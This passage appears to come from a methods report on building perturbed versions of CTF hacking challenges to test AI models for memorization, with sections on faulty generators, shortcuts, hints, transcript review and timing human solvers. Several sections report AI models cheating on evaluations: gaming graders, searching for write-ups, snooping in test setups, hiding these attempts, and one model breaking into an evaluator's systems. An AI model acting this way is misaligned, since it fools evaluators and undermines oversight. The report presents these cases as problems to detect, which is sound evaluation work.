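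The generator picked each key at random, and one of the 100 instances got the key 0. XOR with 0 changes nothing, so that instance's "encrypted" message was the plaintext, and the teams that received it only had to copy the flag. If instances were assigned at random, about 32 of the 3,185 teams would have received it.

The organizers noticed the fault from the submission records. About 9% of submissions were correct for most instances, compared with over 67% for the instance with key 0. Since *ZOR* was worth few points, the fault had little effect on the competition.

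A reference solution would not have revealed that the key was 0. A script that tries all 256 keys also tries 0, finds readable text and submits the right flag. A script that receives the key from the generator works too, because XOR with 0 returns the flag unchanged. The run time would not have revealed the problem either, since trying 256 keys on a short message takes a fraction of a second.

A better test here is to search each instance's files for its own flag before running any solution. The search should ignore case, because XOR with 32 only swaps upper-case and lower-case letters, so a message made of letters is almost as easy to read as with key 0. Other shortcuts need the broader search described in the next section.

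The second case, *Internet Inspection*, had the opposite problem. Its grader rejected correct flags from some teams. The grader was supposed to remove stray spaces and the HTML tag `<td>` from submissions, but it used Python's `strip('<td>')`, which instead removes any of the characters `<`, `t`, `d` and `>` from the ends of the text. A correct submission of "rabbit" would become "rabbi" and be rejected. The generator chose flags at random, and about one in 13 ended in t or d.

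Burket and colleagues had solved several instances of each challenge by hand before the competition without encountering the fault, which they found and fixed about 30 minutes after the start. Submitting all 100 true flags to the grader beforehand would have exposed it and would have been easy to automate. Most of the generated challenges computed their flags from the instance number and a secret, so both the generator and the grader could compute the correct flag.

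In a test for memorization, an unencrypted version like the one in *ZOR* would hide memorization, and a grader like the one in *Internet Inspection* would make a model seem to have memorized challenges when it hadn't. If that grader rejected the true flag on one in 13 perturbed versions, a model that actually solved 80% of each set would score about 6 points lower (80 ÷ 13) on the perturbed set.

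### How many instances to test

If a fault affects a share p of a large pool of instances, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance of meeting the fault at least once, that number has to be 0.05 or less, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Fault | Share of instances | Chance that five tests miss it | Tests for a 95% chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| True flag rejected (*Internet Inspection*) | 1 in 13 | 67% | 38 |
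| Message not encrypted (*ZOR*) | 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |

The *ZOR* figure is larger than the actual pool because the formula assumes a pool so large that testing one instance hardly affects the rest. With 100 instances, one of them faulty, the tester would have to try 95 of them. It makes more sense to test all 100 with a script and have people closely inspect only a few.

Testing every instance is feasible. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) generated ten instances of each of 33 tasks in *ContractBench*, a test of how agents use web services, and the reference solution passed on all 330. One random seed controls all the random elements of an instance, so they can rebuild any instance exactly. ForAllSecure also recommends repeatable generation, with the random values derived from a secret, the challenge's name and the instance number. An evaluator who finds a fault can then recreate the affected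 instance and confirm that the repair worked.

Even if every instance passes, the generator may still be able to produce a bad one. With 256 equally likely keys, the chance that 100 instances include at least one key of 0 is 1 − (255/256)^100, or about 32%, so the picoCTF organizers were only somewhat unlucky to get one. About two batches in three would have contained no zero key, and someone who tested only one of those batches might have reused the generator later. The lasting fix is to exclude the bad values, here by drawing keys from 1 to 255 except 32.

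The same problem could arise with *Dynastic*. Suppose a generator shifts each letter by a × i + b, with a and b drawn at random from 0 to 25, which gives 676 combinations. In the 26 combinations where a is 0, every letter moves by the same amount, so the challenge becomes an ordinary Caesar cipher, or plain text if b is also 0. Another combination, a = 1 and b = 0, reproduces the original cipher, so a memorized script would work. The reference solution would pass on all 27 of these combinations. They make up 4% of the total, so a batch of 100 versions would have about a 98% chance of containing at least one.

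Checking a trial run for unusual results offers some further protection. Zhu and colleagues recommend it alongside an automatic reference solution, because consistent failure on easy tasks may mean they are impossible, and success only on hard ones may indicate a shortcut. But the *ZOR* outlier stood out because it could be compared with 99 other instances of the same challenge. An evaluator with one perturbed version per challenge has no such comparison and must rely more on checking the files and the generator.

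A model may fail a version that the reference solution passes because it made a mistake, or because the instructions were unclear or the grader was too strict. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) suggests turning the log of a failed attempt into an alternative solution script and stepping through it inside the challenge's container. This can show which of these caused the failure.

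### Instances with a different structure

All ten generated challenges in picoCTF 2014 used fixed templates in which only the flag and some constants changed. Burket and colleagues had also built prototypes, called synthesized problems, that changed more. In one, the solver had to find an input that satisfied a set of conditions, and both the conditions and their complexity varied between instances. Another hid files in different types of image. A third was about return-oriented programming, an attack that chains together short pieces of a program's existing code, and asked students to match such pieces with what they do.

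They left these out of the competition because they could not easily ensure that the instances were about equally hard. Running reference solutions would not have solved this problem. A program that searches for valid inputs might solve a set of three simple conditions and a set of 30 interlocking ones in under a second each, while a student might need ten minutes for the first set and a day for the second.

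Burket and colleagues expected structural changes to work better in challenges for beginners. In *Overflow 1*, for instance, students were told which attack to perform, so the difficulty lay in carrying it out with a debugger and working out the buffer length. A new program with the same flaw would probably require about as much work. Advanced challenges often depend on an unusual flaw or a surprising combination of flaws, and the main difficulty is discovering it, so a version with a different flaw or combination is in effect a new challenge.

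## Looking for unintended solutions and for hints gained or lost

A reference solution tests only the route its author planned. Solvers may find an unintended solution, usually an easier one, and modifying the challenge can create or remove one while the reference script keeps working. Modifying the challenge can also add or remove clues. A function name or a phrase in the description often points solvers toward the right attack, and a clue that appears in only one version makes that version easier.

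| What the perturbation does | Example | Effect on a newcomer | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a shortcut | The new build leaves a copy of the flag in a readable folder | Easier | Hides memorization |
| Closes a shortcut | A newer library blocks an easy route that worked on the original | Harder | Looks like memorization |
| Adds a hint | A new function name in *Dynastic* describes the cipher | Easier | Hides memorization |
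| Removes a hint | The new story for *Dynastic* leaves out the Roman emperor | Harder | Looks like memorization |

### How shortcuts appear and disappear

Some shortcuts come from leftover files. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file that was accidentally accessible to them. Building a perturbed version can leave the flag in new places, such as the generator's log, an old copy of the source code, the file history or an image's metadata. The original may also have leftovers that the rebuild removes.

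A shortcut can also come from another challenge on the same server. At SekaiCTF 2023, several web challenges shared one address. *SekaiCTF 2023 WriteUps* (2023) describes breaking into an easy one and using it to steal a login cookie for a harder one, *Leakless Note*, without using the flaw its author had planned. An evaluator who hosts the original alone but the perturbed version next to other challenges could give the perturbed version the same kind of shortcut.

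Weak parameters are harder to spot because, like the zero key in *ZOR*, they can be valid values. In *amateursctf 2023 blogpost*, an organizer describes a game that players had to win at a certain rate. The expected strategy won 85% of the time, but a bug made 87.5% possible. The organizer raised the required rate from 84% to 87.5% so that players would have to find the bug. The organizer believes that all the teams that solved the challenge instead kept the 85% strategy and replayed the game until they got lucky.

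How well this works depends on the number of rounds. In a 200-round game, a player who wins 85% of rounds on average would reach 87.5% about one time in five. In a 2,000-round game, the same player would reach it less than once in a thousand games. An evaluator who shortened the game to save time would therefore create a shortcut without changing the rules or the required rate.

Build settings can add or remove ways to solve a challenge even when the source code stays the same. In *Solving "includer's revenge" from hxp ctf 2021 without controlling any files*, loknop says the organizers of that web challenge hardened the PHP installation so that known solutions would fail. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents turn known bugs into working attacks. Turning on the standard system defenses cut the number of successful attacks by Anthropic's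 Claude Mythos from 157 to 45. That change was deliberate, but a newer compiler with different defaults could make a similar one by accident.

Moving a challenge to another platform carries the same risk. OOO, the organizers of the DEF CON CTF, had to port a challenge from physical hardware to an emulator shortly before their 2020 competition, and some "extra" vulnerability paths stopped working.

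A shortcut affects the solve rate only if solvers use it. hxp, a team that runs its own competition, published the easier solution to its 2021 challenge *counter* because all the teams seemed to have used the harder one. The evaluator therefore needs to know both which solutions exist and which ones solvers use.

### What "revenge" challenges show

Competition organizers sometimes discover an unintended solution while the contest is running. They may then leave the flawed challenge up and release a repaired copy, often with "revenge" in its name. *ImaginaryCTF 2023* (2023) quotes the description of one such copy from ImaginaryCTF, which calls the first version "super easy". These pairs are natural experiments in how removing an unintended solution affects a challenge's difficulty.

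UIUCTF 2023 had two such pairs. In *Vimjail*, players had to read a flag from inside a text editor with many of its commands blocked. The description of version 1.5, reproduced in *uiuctf 2023*, reads "Fixed unintended solve in vimjail1". The solve counts come from *[UIUCTF 2023] Vimjail {1,2}{,.5}* (2023):

| Pair | Teams that solved the first version | Teams that solved the reissue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
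| *Vimjail* 1 and 1.5 | 114 | 106 | −7% |
| *Vimjail* 2 and 2.5 | 64 | 54 | −16% |

The slight drop in the counts doesn't show that the versions were almost equally hard. Teams that had already solved the first version knew the setting and perhaps the intended route, which made the reissue easier for them. They could also compare the two sets of files to see what the organizers had repaired. But a reissue usually leaves teams less time. The counts also don't include how many teams tried each version or how many had used the shortcut. To measure the effect of closing a shortcut, an evaluator needs separate groups of solvers, each given only one version.

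A repair may also fail to remove every unintended solution. hxp's *Code Blue CTF Quals 2018* describes a solution to the challenge *something revenge* that the challenge's author confirmed was unintended. According to *2025 idekctf CTFinder Writeup*, a web challenge's author at idekCTF 2025 decided against a reissue because they could still see possible bypasses in the patched code and had too little time to test it. If the repair missed a shortcut, teams that had already solved the challenge would in effect get double points.

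Changes made alongside a repair can turn the repaired challenge into a new one. In *Noisy CRC*, also from SekaiCTF 2023, a server returned a checksum of a secret key, hidden among two random values. Players could choose a number that went into each calculation, and the intended solution relied on a missing check on that number. *SekaiCTF 2023 WriteUps* describes a different method that didn't need the gap and took 40 queries. The follow-up, *Noisier CRC*, added the check, but it also hid each checksum among 12 random values and allowed only 133 queries. That 40-query method would now have needed 171, so it failed too, and the solution required further mathematics. If the organizers had added only the check, the method would still have worked.

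### Hints that guide a solver legitimately

A shortcut lets the solver avoid the planned work, while a hint helps the solver figure out what that work is. Challenge authors often include hints on purpose, but some hints come from the way they write code.

The plainest hints are usually in the title and description. According to the description of *Noisy CRC* on CTFtime, a CRC, a common kind of checksum, can leak information about the original text, and players can choose the "generator polynomial". A newcomer therefore knows what to read about and which input to experiment with. Removing "CRC" only from the title would make little difference to a newcomer, because the script also has a function named getCRC16. The evaluator has to check whether a hint appears elsewhere before deciding that a change has removed it.

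Identifiers and comments are clues that evaluators often change, since renaming is easy. Renaming a function from check_padding to f3, for example, removes a hint to look at the padding. Familiar constants are also clues in compiled programs, where the original names may be gone. Many encryption and hashing methods use fixed numbers that an experienced solver or a search tool recognizes at once. hxp's explanation of a reverse engineering challenge starts from the unusual constants in the decompiled code, which suggest that the program converts integers into another representation. Splitting each constant into a sum of two others leaves the calculation unchanged but removes this clue.

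Even a list of forbidden operations can hint at the solution. The CTF Team at the University of British Columbia (2024) attacked a challenge that blocked many features of Python, and tried to infer the solution from what the author had banned and allowed. One permitted operation looked suspicious, but the team found no use for it. Adding a ban to close a shortcut can therefore give solvers a hint, or mislead them and waste their time.

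### How to search

The search goes from checks that a script can do to ones that need people.

1. **List everything the solver receives.** This includes the title, description, category, points, file names, comments, identifiers, readable text inside programs, constants, metadata, error messages, software versions and reachable servers. It also includes the test instructions and installed tools. *introducing docent*, which presents a tool for analyzing agent transcripts, reports that adding missing software packages raised GPT-4o's solve rate on the InterCode benchmark from 68.6% to 78%. If only one version's environment has a needed package, the difference will look like a difference in difficulty.

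2. **Run cheap automatic attempts on both versions.** A script can search every file for the flag in plain, reversed or commonly encoded form, try standard decoders and default passwords, and test small ranges of keys. The evaluator should look into any attempt that works on only one version, as the Trithemius decoder does with *Dynastic*. An attempt that works on both still matters, because solvers may find it more easily on one of them.

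3. **Give the versions to testers who don't know the intended route.** Each tester should try only one version of a given challenge, since the first would help with the second. Afterwards, testers describe how they got the flag, which clues they used and what misled them. The author of the perturbed version is a poor tester, because someone who knows the solution tends to follow it and reads hints into text that others would ignore.

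4. **Read the successful attempts and label the route each one took.** Failed attempts deserve a look too, since a solver may have found a shortcut and run out of time.

Testing will still miss some shortcuts. CryptoHack's *cyber apocalypse 2021* reports that its team spent about a month writing and playtesting challenges for a competition, but the almost 10,000 players found a couple of unintended solutions. If one solver in 1,000 would notice a particular shortcut, five testers have a 99.5% chance of missing it, while about ten of 10,000 players would find it. A shortcut that rare would barely change the human solve rate. Models might find it more often, though, and several models may find the same shortcut. On CVE-Bench, a test that uses known flaws in real web applications, CAISI found several tasks with loopholes that more than one model had exploited.

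### Sorting successes by route

The evaluator reads the transcript of each success and labels the route the solver took.

| Label | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|
| Intended route | The solver uses the planned flaw in the planned way |
| Variant | The solver uses the planned flaw with a different technique |
| Shortcut in the challenge | The solver uses another flaw, a weak value or a lucky guess |
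| Leak from the test setup | The flag or solution comes from a stray file, the grader or a neighboring server |
| Outside help | The solver finds the flag or a write-up online |
| No visible route | The flag appears without an attack that produces it |

The last label covers cases like those of Milner and colleagues, and needs a closer look to tell reasoning from recall.

The labels matter because unintended solutions can be common. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report that models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and at least 4.8% of its logs from an internal version of CVE-Bench. In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request that exploited a particular flaw and put the server into an endless loop. It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader accepted the result because the server had stopped responding.

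A later audit, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found much higher rates of cheating. It ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges under three sets of instructions, and all 1,518 transcripts were checked for web searches for solutions and for snooping in the test setup. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%), but only 132 passes (26.1% of attempts) involved neither. The other 78 passes were about 15% of the 506 attempts, roughly 50 times CAISI's figure for Cybench. The agents in this study had web search tools, and many of the models were newer than CAISI's.

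However, the two groups in this audit don't match the labels in the table. The audit would count a model as cheating if it searched for a write-up, found nothing and then solved the challenge by itself, but would count a model as clean if it exploited an unplanned flaw in the target. To compare two versions of a challenge, the evaluator needs to know which action produced the flag.

AI reviewers can do much of the transcript reading. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models read each transcript along with a list of known kinds of cheating, the official score and the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average of at least 5. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, reviewers raised false alarms about unintended solutions,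 particularly on CTF challenges, until CAISI gave them the write-ups and solution files. A reviewer of a perturbed challenge needs the solution to that version, since it might otherwise flag a correct attack for differing from the original solution.

ExploitGym used two AI models to confirm that agents had attacked the intended flaw, and *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* reports that the models agreed on 94% of 313 tasks. If the models make mistakes about as often as they disagree, they could still mislabel one or two attempts out of 25. People should therefore read at least the attempts on which the models disagree.

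Kouremetis and colleagues found that their AI judge missed more in transcripts of over 100 messages, where a single revealing command could be far from the start. They added a program that searched for suspicious commands. Where the program and the judge disagreed, they had the judge reconsider its verdict, and they sent the remaining cases to a person. The program also flagged innocent actions, such as reading the flag file as part of a real attack on the target. The judge's weakness on long transcripts matters for paired versions because a perturbation that makes attempts longer could also make shortcuts on that version harder for the reviewer to notice.

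Asking the model how it got the flag is unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this and reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat and often didn't mention them in their written reasoning. AISI also describes a challenge that was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept trying to cheat and even ran code on an outside service to get into AISI's evaluation systems. Many shortcut attempts on only one version are therefore a reason to check whether that version's intended route still works.

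### When similar totals hide different routes

Suppose solvers who have seen neither version make 25 attempts at each. The evaluator reads the transcripts and gets these invented results:

| Outcome | Original | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the intended route | 18 | 10 |
| Solved by a shortcut | 2 | 8 |
| Not solved | 5 | 7 |
| Total solved | 20 (80%) | 18 (72%) |

Success by the intended route fell from 72% to 40%, but success by the shortcut rose by 24 percentage points, so the totals differ by only 8 points and the versions look about equally hard. A model that rarely notices the shortcut could do much worse on the perturbed version without having memorized anything. If a model always finds the shortcut, it could do better on the perturbed version, which would mask its memorization of the original.

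The 32-point drop may overstate or understate how much harder the intended route became, because someone who finds a shortcut stops looking and might otherwise have solved the challenge as planned. On the perturbed version, the intended route would have between 10 and 18 successes, depending on how many of the eight shortcut users would have solved it that way. The same reasoning gives 18 to 20 for the original. The loss on the intended route could therefore range from 0 to 10 attempts, or 0 to 40 points, even before allowing for chance.

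Leaving out the shortcut attempts gives success rates of 18 of 23 (78%) for the original and 10 of 17 (59%) for the perturbed version. This doesn't solve the problem, because the comparison is fair only if the solvers who found the shortcut were otherwise as likely to succeed as the rest. They may have been the most skilled solvers, or the ones who were stuck.

In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, GPT-5.4 passed about as many of the 23 Cybench challenges when told not to cheat, but the way it passed them changed considerably. Without the instruction, it passed 10, only 2 of them without cheating. With a short instruction, it passed 11, 9 of them cleanly. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 19 passes, 8 of them clean, to 20 passes, all clean. Each model made only one attempt per challenge under each condition, so chance may have contributed, but the results suggest that these models could legitimately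 solve many of the challenges on which they had cheated.

The better remedy is to close the shortcut and repeat the test with new solvers. If the original has the same shortcut, the evaluator should close it there too, then rerun both reference solutions to check that they still work. *CVE-Bench v2.0* reports that agents' success rates fell after the revision closed loopholes in *CVE-Bench*. Scores from before and after a repair are not comparable, so the tested model has to run on the repaired versions of both challenges.

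If a shortcut can't be closed, a rule against it may help. CAISI now states in its CVE-Bench instructions that an attempt fails if the agent causes the required damage without using the specified flaw. It recommends enforcing such rules by reviewing transcripts, since otherwise models that ignore the rules would score higher than models that follow them. Both versions of the challenge need the same rules, worded so that they don't reveal where the shortcut is.

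### A lost hint or a lost memory cue

Changing a challenge's title or story can lower a model's score for two reasons. The old text may have contained useful information, in which case solvers new to the challenge also do worse without it. It may also have helped the model recognize the challenge and recall a solution, and losing that cue is part of the memorization effect. The renaming and paraphrasing that Benkraouda and colleagues used in *Reveree* can remove both the useful information and the cue.

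An evaluator can separate them by adding a third version with a neutral hint, one that gives a newcomer the same help without the original's wording. For *Dynastic*, the evaluator could replace the picture of a Roman emperor with a remark about the general who crossed the Rubicon. A solver would still have to think of Caesar and then of his cipher. A hint that named the Caesar cipher would make the challenge easier than the original, so a recovery in the score would prove little.

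Suppose the tested model makes 25 attempts at each version, with the code unchanged throughout:

| Version | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original title and story | 20 |
| New title and story, no hint | 12 |
| New title and story, neutral hint | 17 |

The neutral hint recovers five of the eight lost solves, which suggests that those five depended on the information in the old text. The other three losses could be due to the lost memory cue, surface sensitivity or chance. There would be no sign of a memory cue if the score had returned to 20, and the information in the hint would explain none of the fall if the score had stayed at 12.

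This reading holds only if the neutral hint is as useful as the old one. The evaluator can test that with solvers who have never seen the challenge. If so, they should do about equally well with either hint. If they also do as well with no hint, the old text probably didn't help newcomers, so removing it didn't make the challenge harder for them.

The neutral hint can still trigger recall of the original, since a model trained on the write-up may associate any mention of Caesar with *Dynastic*. Some of the recovered solves would then come from memorization, and the evaluator would overestimate the change in difficulty. The evaluator can check for this with a second neutral hint on a different theme, such as a remark about sliding one alphabet along another. If newcomers find the two hints equally useful but the tested model does much better with the Roman one, the Roman theme may be triggering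 recall.

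## Timing people on both versions

The most direct way to find out whether a perturbation made a challenge harder for people is to time people on both versions. Published human times for the original are often available from the competition where it first appeared, but they measure something different from new times on the perturbed version. Using them would halve the work, but it wouldn't replace timing people on both.

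### Where human difficulty data come from

| Source | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First solve time | How long after a challenge's release the first team solves it | Reflects one very fast team, which may have worked on other challenges first |
| Number of solving teams | How many teams solve it before the competition ends | Depends on how many teams try it and how long it stays open |
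| Timed individual attempts | How long each person works on it under known conditions | Costs a lot, and people differ widely |
| Expert estimates | How long an expert thinks it would take | May be too high or too low |

Cybench's first solve times are less precise than they look, because Zhang and colleagues had to reconstruct them from the records each competition left. *Dynastic*, with a time of nine minutes, comes from a contest with 4,493 teams run by the company Hack The Box. The researchers found no list of first solves, so they used the earliest time among the eight teams that had solved every challenge. Another team may have been faster. For *MOTP*, from the Hong Kong contest HKCert, they had only an announcement that four teams had solved it, made 4 hours and 52 minutes after the start. Because the challenge was labeled easy, Cybench assumes that the organizers released it with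 the second wave, at four hours, and records a time of 52 minutes. If it was in the first wave, the true figure is more than five times as long.

The number of teams that solve a challenge depends less on any one team than the first solve time does. The two measures agreed closely in Irregular's test of SOLVE, but a familiar topic or a place near the top of the list of challenges can attract more teams to a challenge without making it easier.

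When nobody has timed people on a task, experts can estimate how long it takes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of hacking tasks, over a third of which have measured expert times, while the rest have estimates. AISI warns that the estimates could be too high or too low, and that other experts might be faster or slower than the ones it timed. The data are thinnest for long tasks, since only six take eight hours or more and AISI has few human times for them.

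Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, published a similar study in 2026. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, it used 291 tasks with time estimates that ten professional hackers had calibrated. The recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, asked for at least 6 to 12 hours of work and offered 30 or more hours to people whose skills fitted the tasks well. Ten people working 30 hours each would supply 300 hours, and having three people attempt each of 30 three-hour tasks would take 270 of them. Even a well-funded study therefore has to rely partly on judgment.

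A 30% error hardly matters when ranking tasks that range from seconds to a day, but it could hide the whole effect of a perturbation. An expert who estimates both versions will probably make some of the same errors on each, as with SOLVE scores, so comparing the two estimates can give a useful warning that the difficulty has changed. Estimates can't replace timing, because an expert who knows the solution has to guess how long a newcomer would take to find it.

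Human times also don't always match model performance, as the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes about Cybench's difficulty labels. In the original Cybench tests, all eight models solved *Dynastic*, but none solved *Urgent*, which had taken people only four minutes.

### Why a competition time is not a baseline

Suppose 20 people try the perturbed *Dynastic* in a laboratory and take 30 minutes on average, compared with the nine minutes recorded for the original. The perturbation may not have caused any of the difference.

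A competition team can put several people on one challenge or divide the challenges among its members, and it chooses the order in which to attempt them. All the Hack The Box times in Cybench run from the start of the contest, so a team that starts with the easy challenges will have a long recorded time on a hard one, even if it solves the hard one quickly once it begins. The 6 hours and 8 minutes for *Flecks of Gold* may therefore include hours of work on other challenges.

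Incentives differ too. The first team to solve a challenge may get extra points, a prize and some prestige, while a laboratory participant on an hourly wage has no reason to hurry. A team can also leave a long key search running on a powerful machine and work on something else, while a participant working alone in a laboratory may have to wait for the same search to finish on a laptop.

Skill is usually the largest difference between solvers. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) reports individual solve times at several levels of experience. On one challenge, *CorpoFeed*, beginners averaged 3.0 hours, intermediate solvers 1.7 and experts 0.6. Across all levels, the mean was 1.78 hours and the standard deviation 1.76 hours. If solve times follow a lognormal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, the times of two randomly chosen solvers will typically differ by a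 factor of more than two.

With that much variation, the fastest time depends heavily on how many people try. The next table shows this for an imaginary challenge that takes the median solver 60 minutes, assuming that solve times have the same spread and that everyone starts at once and works independently.

| Number of solvers | Typical time of the fastest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes |
| 20, as in a small laboratory study | 13 minutes |
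| 831, the number of teams in Glacier, another Cybench competition | 4.4 minutes |
| 4,493, the number of teams in the Hack The Box contest | 3.0 minutes |

A challenge with a first solve time of three minutes could therefore take an ordinary solver an hour. This difference has already caused trouble in AI research. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) used first solve times as the main reference point for estimating human times on other CTF challenges, and found that the best models at the time solved half of the tasks that took people six minutes. In later discussion, Peters agreed that first solve times describe the fastest group rather than a typical expert, and that this might help explain why the six-minute figure was so much lower than those in similar research on software engineering. A later note, *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025), added that the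 human estimates had relied heavily on AI assistance and that Peters planned to pay a security expert for new ones.

Even two versions from the same competition can be hard to compare. The first solve time was 35 minutes for *Noisy CRC* and 85 minutes for its harder follow-up, *Noisier CRC*. As with the *Vimjail* reissues, teams that had solved the first version had a head start on the second, so the 50-minute gap may understate the difference in difficulty.

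The evaluator can still use competition times to decide which original challenges people can finish in one session and how experienced the participants need to be.

### AI agents in recent competitions

The first solve time of a recent challenge may be an AI agent's rather than a human's. At the Dragos OT CTF 2025, a contest on the security of industrial systems, an AI agent called CAI reached 10,000 points in 5.42 hours. The top human teams took 6.43 hours on average, according to *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025). The agent later lost its lead and finished with 18,900 points, while one human team reached 19,900.

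People can also compete with help from agents. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers NeuroGrid, a three-day Hack The Box competition in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. Experienced teams were considerably more productive with agents, while less skilled teams did worse with them. The teams that used agents were not the same teams that competed without them, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* reports that agents solve challenges in live contests, but its case studies are observational.

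AI has probably shortened some first solve times, but none of these sources compares equally hard challenges from before and after agents became common, so the size of the effect is unknown. An evaluator can't correct for it with a fixed factor, because strong teams seem to gain much more than weak ones. First solves usually come from strong teams, so AI has probably changed those times most. Times from older contests, such as *Dynastic*'s from early 2024, are less likely to be affected.

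### One version per person

A valid comparison needs new times for both versions, from similar people under the same conditions. Having everyone solve both would bias the comparison, because someone who has worked out that *Dynastic* shifts each letter by i will need very little time for a version that shifts it by 3i + 5.

Letting half the participants start with the original and half with the perturbed version doesn't fix this. Suppose newcomers take 40 minutes on the original and 60 on the perturbed version, and anyone who has already solved one takes 5 minutes on the other. Averaged over both orders, the original takes 22.5 minutes and the perturbed version 32.5, so the measured difference is 10 minutes instead of 20.

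Each person should therefore get only one version of a given challenge. With several challenges, everyone can still work on both originals and perturbed versions. Here is the allocation for four challenges:

| | Challenge 1 | Challenge 2 | Challenge 3 | Challenge 4 | Two anchor challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Original | Perturbed | Original | Perturbed | Same files as group B |
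| Group B | Perturbed | Original | Perturbed | Original | Same files as group A |

Anchor challenges are extra challenges that both groups receive in identical form. If one group is faster on them, it is probably more skilled, and the evaluator can take this into account.

The arithmetic is easiest with ratios. Suppose the groups have these invented median times, and group B takes 25% longer than group A on the anchors:

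| Challenge | Group A | Group B | Perturbed time ÷ original time | Ratio adjusted for skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 min (original) | 60 min (perturbed) | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 48 min (perturbed) | 50 min (original) | 0.96 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 80 min (original) | 110 min (perturbed) | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 30 min (perturbed) | 30 min (original) | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Before the adjustment, people seem to take 50% longer on the perturbed version of challenge 1 than on the original, and slightly less time on the perturbed version of challenge 2. The slower group had the perturbed version of challenge 1, which inflated the ratio of perturbed to original time, so we divide that ratio by 1.25. For challenge 2, the slower group had the original, so we multiply the ratio by 1.25. After the adjustment, both perturbed versions take 20% longer than the originals.

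The evaluator can average the ratios over all four challenges without using the anchors. Group B's slower pace raises the ratio for two challenges and lowers it for the other two by the same factor, so it cancels out in the geometric mean (the fourth root of the product of the four ratios), which is 1.19 in both columns. The anchors matter when the evaluator is deciding which individual pairs to revise.

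Both methods assume that one group is slower by the same factor on every challenge. If group A includes several cryptographers, it may be faster on cryptography but no faster on web security. The anchors should therefore come from the same categories as the test challenges, and each group should get originals and perturbed versions in every category. Luck on a single anchor can also distort the adjustment, so it is better to use at least two.

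Random assignment keeps the groups similar on average, but with the spread seen on *CorpoFeed*, groups of 20 can easily differ by 25% by chance. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can first give everyone a short skills test, rank the participants by score, pair neighbors in the ranking, and toss a coin to decide which member of each pair joins group A. The order of the challenges should vary in the same way in both groups, because a challenge that people always reach last will look harder if they are tired by then.

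### Choosing participants

The participants need enough skill to solve a good share of the challenges, but not so much that they solve everything within minutes. Studies of human hackers often screen for this. *ReSCIND Data Sets*, from the US intelligence agencies' research organization IARPA, describes a study of 420 people who had passed a test of security knowledge. Another study had students and experts work on a CTF for two to six hours after a skills test. Lyptus matched tasks to each expert's specialty. An evaluator comparing two versions can also match challenges to specialties, as long as the match depends on the challenge and not on which version a person will get.

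The evaluator also has to screen out people who already know the original challenge or its write-up. The evaluator can exclude some of them before the study begins by asking about past competitions. Naming the challenge at that stage would be a mistake, because participants could look it up.

Asking people during the session whether they recognize the challenge would bias the comparison. Those who have the original will recognize its title and story, while some who have the perturbed version will not notice that they know it. The evaluator would then exclude a larger share of experienced people from the original's results than from the perturbed version's, which would raise the original's average solve time and make the perturbed version look easier than it is. It is fairer to show everyone the original's title, story and files at the end of the study, ask whether they had seen them before,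 and apply the same exclusion rule to both groups.

### Keeping AI help out

The case for banning AI assistance comes from two studies by the research organization RAND. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gave 157 people a series of hacking challenges and let half of them use AI chatbots. With or without AI, nearly everyone failed the harder attack chains (sequences of steps that make up a full attack). The follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent, with simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge. People had been given eight hours, but Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

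A participant who secretly uses such an agent could appear to be the most skilled person in the study. If one group has a few more of these participants than the other, they could create a false difference between the versions or hide a real one. A rule against AI is hard to enforce when people work at home on their own computers, and web searches may return AI-written answers. It is safer to give participants a machine without internet access, with the same tools and offline manuals for both versions. This setup also matches the conditions of a model test run without a network connection.

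IARPA published a description of one such setup. Each participant worked on a machine with a terminal and a browser, cut off from the outside internet, and had a private copy of the same network. Private copies prevent one person's attack from breaking the challenge for the next person or leaving behind files that make it easier.

The setup must stay the same throughout the study. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run randomized trials of AI systems with human participants. The solutions it documents include standard task libraries and evaluation software with numbered versions. If the setup needs a repair, the evaluator can use the version numbers to tell who worked on which build. The evaluator shouldn't pool times from before and after the repair without checking whether it mattered.

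### Measuring working time

The clock should start when the participant first sees the challenge and stop when the grader accepts the flag. During that time, people take breaks, wait for programs and ask about broken equipment. The software in IARPA's setup lets participants pause the study, which is easier to standardize than asking them to remember how long they were away. Hiding the challenge during a pause makes it harder to use breaks as untimed thinking time. The evaluator can record the total time and the time without breaks, then check whether both lead to the same conclusion.

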